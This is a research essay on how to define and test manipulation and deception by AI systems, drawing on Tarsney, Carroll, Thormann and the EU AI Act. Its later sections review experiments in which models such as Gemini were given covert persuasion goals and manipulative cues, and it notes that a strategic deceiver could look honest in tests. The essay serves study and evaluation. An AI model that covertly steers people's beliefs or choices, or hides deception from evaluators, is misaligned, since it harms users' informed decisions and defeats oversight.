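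In another of their examples, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real plane crashes. A travel assistant that earns a commission on train tickets could do the same. The commission gives it an incentive, and an evaluator could test for intent by telling it that the user has already booked the train and checking whether it still brings up crashes. But its statements are all true, and the user can see which facts it presents, but not why it chose them and left out the millions of flights that landed safely. A definition based on covertness therefore covers this case only if it includes hidden reasons for choosing facts.

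Measuring covertness is difficult too. An evaluator could ask users whether they noticed a system influencing them, but users may be wrong, and some tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. The designers may not know what the system is doing either. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well people understand the system's operation. This is a loose proxy, since a user could understand in general how the travel assistant earns its money and still not notice what it left out of a particular answer.

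### Harm and natural shifts

Not all manipulation clearly harms people. Registering everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, largely because people don't bother to change a default. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, and others would say that overriding someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

To measure harm, an evaluator has to compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. The simplest comparison is with how the person was before, but this treats every change as suspect, even though people also change without AI and some changes AI causes are good, as when a news recommender leaves its readers better informed. An alternative is to compare against "natural shifts", meaning how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and co-authors tried to estimate these for recommender systems in 2022.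 In related work, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues let the designer name a "delicate state", such as a person's moods or beliefs, that the system should have no incentive to change. The designer also specifies how that state would naturally develop.

Suppose a voter starts out 40% confident that a new tax is a good idea. Without an AI assistant she would have reached 50% by election day, but with one she reaches 70%. The assistant seems to have moved her 30 points from her starting point, but she would have moved 10 points without it, so its effect was 20 points. Neither number measures whether the assistant used good arguments.

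Calling a shift "natural" also involves value judgements. In the draft of their paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what "without the system" should mean for a recommender: random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Each gives a different baseline, and none is obviously neutral. A voter who doesn't use the assistant might spend the evening watching campaign adverts. The problem is clearest with the maths tutor. Without it, the students would have gone on getting fractions wrong, so the further a good tutor moves them from their natural shift, the better. Someone therefore has to decide which beliefs a system may change and in which direction, which again raises the question of who decides what is true.

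### The "as if" definition

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, quotes a definition from a preprint by Carroll and colleagues, which says that an AI system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly. Carroll and colleagues dropped this definition from the version published in October 2023, where they say there is no consensus definition, although their conclusion still describes intent in "as if" terms. Ward and colleagues still quote part of the preprint's wording while citing the published paper, and complain that its meaning is unclear.

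The draft's definition includes "as if" to cover systems with no real incentive. One example is a lookup table, a fixed list of responses that has never been optimised for anything. If it happened to covertly influence everyone it interacted with, across many settings, it would count as manipulative. If it did this to one person in one setting and otherwise behaved at random, it probably would not.

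The problem is that any behaviour looks like the pursuit of some incentive. For any action *x*, one can write an objective that awards 1 for doing *x* and 0 for everything else, and a system that does *x* then appears to pursue it. The draft suggests counting only objectives that are much simpler than the behaviour they explain. "Keep people watching" is a short explanation for thousands of recommendations, but explaining the lookup table's single success would take an objective as complicated as the behaviour itself. The restriction is sensible but leaves open how much simpler the objective has to be.

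Tarsney objects that the definition still raises most of the difficulties of attributing intentions. A system such as the overconfident chatbot might push people consistently in one direction even though its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of incentives.

### How the EU AI Act combines these ideas

Legislators have had to choose some combination of these features. Franklin and colleagues quote the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, and the law that the EU passed in 2024 kept the same basic structure. Under Article 5, the ban on manipulative AI applies only if all of these are true:

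1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is likely to.

The third condition applies the natural-shift comparison to a single decision. The phrase "objective or effect" covers distortion that nobody intended, which helps with systems that learn to manipulate on their own. But the word "purposefully" still applies to manipulative techniques. Franklin and colleagues propose interpreting it using Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent, so that it would cover systematic patterns of behaviour but not chance events. A regulator who took this advice would face the problems of testing for intent.

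The harm condition excludes many cases. The travel assistant's crash stories may well have impaired an informed decision, but ending up on a slower train is hardly significant harm. Franklin and colleagues also worry about the focus on behaviour, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect that person's actions only years later. They would extend the ban to distorting people's preferences.

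Chatbots may cause harm through hundreds of conversations that each look trivial. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from reinforcing someone's low mood over months or years. He also expects little from the Act's transparency rules, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI, and he cites growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can make users trust it more.

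## What an informed person would endorse, and what current tests measure

Defining manipulation by method requires deciding which methods are fair, which is difficult, and defining it by intent requires evidence about what happens inside a model. Tarsney avoids both problems by comparing what someone believes or chooses after a statement with what they would believe or choose if they knew more.

### Tarsney's definitions

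Tarsney's standard is what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". For a given question or choice, this means that the person has all the available relevant information in front of them, and enough time to deliberate given how difficult it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. He then defines two ways in which a statement, of any length, can mislead:

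- It is **deceptive** if it tends to move the person's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- It is **manipulative** if it tends to move their behaviour in a choice further from what they would endorse under those conditions.

Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 60% chance that a new bus lane will shorten her journey, and would say 70% after reading all the traffic studies. A chatbot shows her only the favourable studies, and she moves to 95%. She is now further from 70% than when she started, so the chatbot has deceived her, even if every study is real and the bus lane does shorten her journey.

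For the general case, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *q* is the probability she would endorse and *p* is the one she holds, the divergence is:

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With *q* at 0.7, the divergence rises from about 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when *p* is 0.6 to about 0.32 when *p* is 0.95. If the chatbot had moved her only to 0.75, it would have made her slightly overconfident without deceiving her, and the divergence would have fallen to about 0.006.

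Choices have no obvious distance between them, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone pick an option they would rank lower, once informed, than the one they would have picked without the statement. This definition covers the travel assistant that tells true stories about plane crashes. If a traveller who had seen the safety statistics would still rather fly, the stories are manipulative. An evaluator doesn't need to know about the commission on train tickets, or whether the traveller noticed what the assistant left out.

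### Why he leaves out machine minds and objective truth

Kenton and colleagues left out intent because it is hard to establish. Tarsney agrees, but he leaves out mental states mainly because the practical danger lies in the effects. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous regardless of its mental states.

He also rejects an objective standard, under which persuasion would be legitimate if the person ended up with beliefs that were true or fitted the evidence. A system trained to meet that standard might mislead people for their own good. It could hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. The standard would also leave developers or regulators to decide which beliefs are justified and which choices are good.

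Tarsney keeps semi-ideal conditions modest for the same reason. He wants conditions that researchers could create, at least approximately, so that they can find out what people believe in them instead of guessing. He therefore doesn't assume that the person reasons well, or even draws the right conclusion from the records they see. The standard also sensibly implies that the doctor who blamed an ulcer on stress in 1975 did not deceive the patient, if the patient would have agreed after seeing everything known at the time.

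### The trusted assistant

Tarsney uses the case of a very trustworthy assistant to distinguish his approach from that of Kenton and colleagues. Suppose an assistant that has given a user good advice for years tells her to move her savings to a cheaper fund, and she does so without thinking. The advice arguably bypassed her deliberation, so if it also earned the assistant a good rating, Kenton and colleagues' definition could count it as manipulation. Tarsney's definition would not, because she would endorse the move if she looked into it.

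That seems the better verdict, since people follow good advice from doctors and accountants in the same way. But trust also makes people easy to steer. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular billboards. If the detour adds five minutes to his trip, an informed driver would presumably object, so the app has manipulated him under this definition. If the two routes are equally good, the definition doesn't count the choice as manipulation, even though the app has used his trust to sell advertising.

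Some methods that many people would object to also don't count as manipulation under this definition. If a smoker would endorse quitting once informed, a chatbot that invents a dead friend to make him quit has deceived him about the friend but has not manipulated his choice to quit. A chatbot that shows him pictures of diseased lungs on the evening after a funeral has not manipulated that choice either.

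### Bad reasoning and honest mistakes

Informed people can still reason badly. Suppose a woman is 50% confident that a vaccine is safe, but if she spent a week with all the evidence, she would misread it and her confidence would fall to 30%. By Tarsney's definition, an accurate explanation that raised her confidence to 90% would be deceptive, while a false rumour that lowered it to 35% would not be. Tarsney accepts some results like this in order to avoid paternalism. He trusts that people who see both sides of an argument will respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously. This assumption is more plausible for bus lanes than for subjects on which people have strong loyalties.

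Thormann raises a different objection in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 draft. In one example, a language model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. It repeats the claim to a user, links to a forum post as its source, and convinces the user. By Tarsney's definition this is deceptive, although the model has only repeated a mistake. Many hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident, would also count as deceptive.

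Thormann would reserve "strategic deception" for systems with internal states that work roughly like beliefs and desires. The system must represent a claim as false, have the goal of making the listener believe it, and act as it does because it represents that action as a way to achieve the goal. Thormann argues that such a system is more dangerous because it can adapt to each listener, and that a skilled deceiver might behave exactly like an honest system in tests. Researchers have found patterns inside language models that track whether statements are true, but Thormann acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these patterns play the required role in deception.

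Thormann also grants that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception. Tarsney's definition suits a filter that protects readers, which should catch the emoji claim even if it misleads them only by accident. A developer who wants to know whether a model is strategically deceiving its users needs a definition closer to Thormann's.

### A test with three measurements

Tarsney's definitions lead directly to an experiment. An evaluator would measure:

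1. what people believe or choose at the start;
2. what they believe or choose after seeing the system's output;
3. what they endorse in the best approximation of semi-ideal conditions that the evaluator can manage.

The system is misleading if it tends to move people away from the third. The evaluator would have to repeat this with many people and many questions, which Tarsney admits is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of work, and developers can cheaply produce many variants of each model.

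One shortcut, which Tarsney takes from Owain Evans and colleagues, is to ask a truthful AI system whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. But people who see an advert or a campaign message often can't ask the system anything, and others won't think to. Tarsney himself proposes running the expensive experiment once per generation of AI and using the results to train "defensive systems" that would add missing context to other systems' output. He would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output, so that readers could see whether someone had told the model to mislead.

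### Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues took the first two measurements in the most thorough published trial so far. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of something, such as a policy or an investment, from 0 to 100, then learned more about it and rated it again. Afterwards they could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

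A control group read flip cards that favoured one side. Everyone else talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. For half of them, its instructions also told it to use particular manipulative cues. For the other half, the instructions didn't mention cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt their environment, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A language model acting as judge checked the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't.

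Using more than three times as many cues made little difference to the outcome. The table shows the percentage of participants who became more convinced, counting only those who started out neutral or already on the side that the model or cards favoured.

| Domain | Flip cards | Gemini, no instruction to use cues | Gemini, instructed to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
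| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In public policy, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two Gemini groups. In finance, only the outcome in the table did. Health was an exception because the model instructed to use cues also changed more opponents' minds.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the environment were associated with more. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

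The cue counts are also unreliable. The judge matched expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary raters only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder replies, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the ordinary raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People disagreed about what counted as a cue even with written definitions and examples, although Barnhill's advice to look for specific features should make labelling easier.

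### What the missing measurement would add

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because people may have responded to legitimate persuasion, manipulation or both. Gemini had its largest effects in finance, for example, and one explanation the researchers offer is that conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details than flip cards did. If so, some of the effect that looks like successful manipulation came from people learning about investments.

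The third measurement would help to separate the two. The researchers had Gemini argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others. Similar groups of people should reach similar views, on average, once informed. So if Gemini raised support for the policy in one group and lowered it in the other, it must have moved at least one group away from its informed view, but without the third measurement the trial can't show which.

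Tarsney may be too pessimistic about the cost for a major model. Paying 1,000 participants to spend an eight-hour day studying the evidence would cost $160,000 at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed for labellers. A large AI company could easily afford that, though not for every variant of every model. It is harder to decide what evidence to give participants on a subject such as police use of facial recognition, and whether a day is long enough.

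### Tests that count any change of mind

Some evaluations don't try to separate manipulation from other persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, mentions "unfair cognitive influence" in its definition, but then states that a significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation. In its new experiments, ten AI models tried to change another model's opinions. Any shift in the intended direction counted as a success, and success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. Like Barnes's benchmarks, these success rates don't distinguish sound arguments from lies.

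They then trained two smaller models to resist persuasion, and in one of them the same measure, average opinion shift, fell by 62%. They present this as a defence against manipulation, but a model that had stopped responding to good arguments would also show a smaller shift.

In another 2026 paper, *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation. They had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and an AI judge scored each conversation for 15 strategies. The judge also read the reasoning that each model wrote before replying, which the simulated user couldn't see. This reasoning provides some evidence of intent, provided that it reflects what produced the reply.

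One of their results suggests that the judge flags manipulation too readily. When they instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency fell, but its scores for obfuscation and "tactical deception" rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may just have phrased its answers more cautiously. If so, the benchmark counts some careful hedging as covert manipulation.

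In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. When the interface pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards that objective. These warnings are a small step towards semi-ideal conditions, since they give people one very relevant fact. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result can't show whether similar warnings would also put people off good advice.

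### Whether appeals to evidence are a sign of legitimacy

If rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence, a simple test would be whether a system relies on facts or on emotional tactics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide a good check on this idea in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They told the models either to use one of eight strategies or simply to be as persuasive as possible.

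The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. It seems reassuring that the models were most persuasive when they argued from evidence.

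However, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. One of these methods was close to what Barnes had feared. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this increased both the persuasive effect and the number of claims, without any instruction to mislead people.

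The sheer number of claims may also persuade people. When instructed to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The average conversation in the study lasted nine minutes, which would leave about 20 seconds to read and assess each claim. Few people could assess claims that quickly, so some may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

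Later experiments fit this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems persuaded people more, and wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human message lengths and typing speeds, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. The result doesn't settle why volume helps, because someone who reads more good reasons should also be more convinced.

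One way to find out is to give people time to check. In the 2025 study, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But these people had time without the full evidence, and the rest of the effect may have faded because they forgot the arguments. Fact-checking the replies would remove the false claims, but it would not help the commuter who read only favourable studies.
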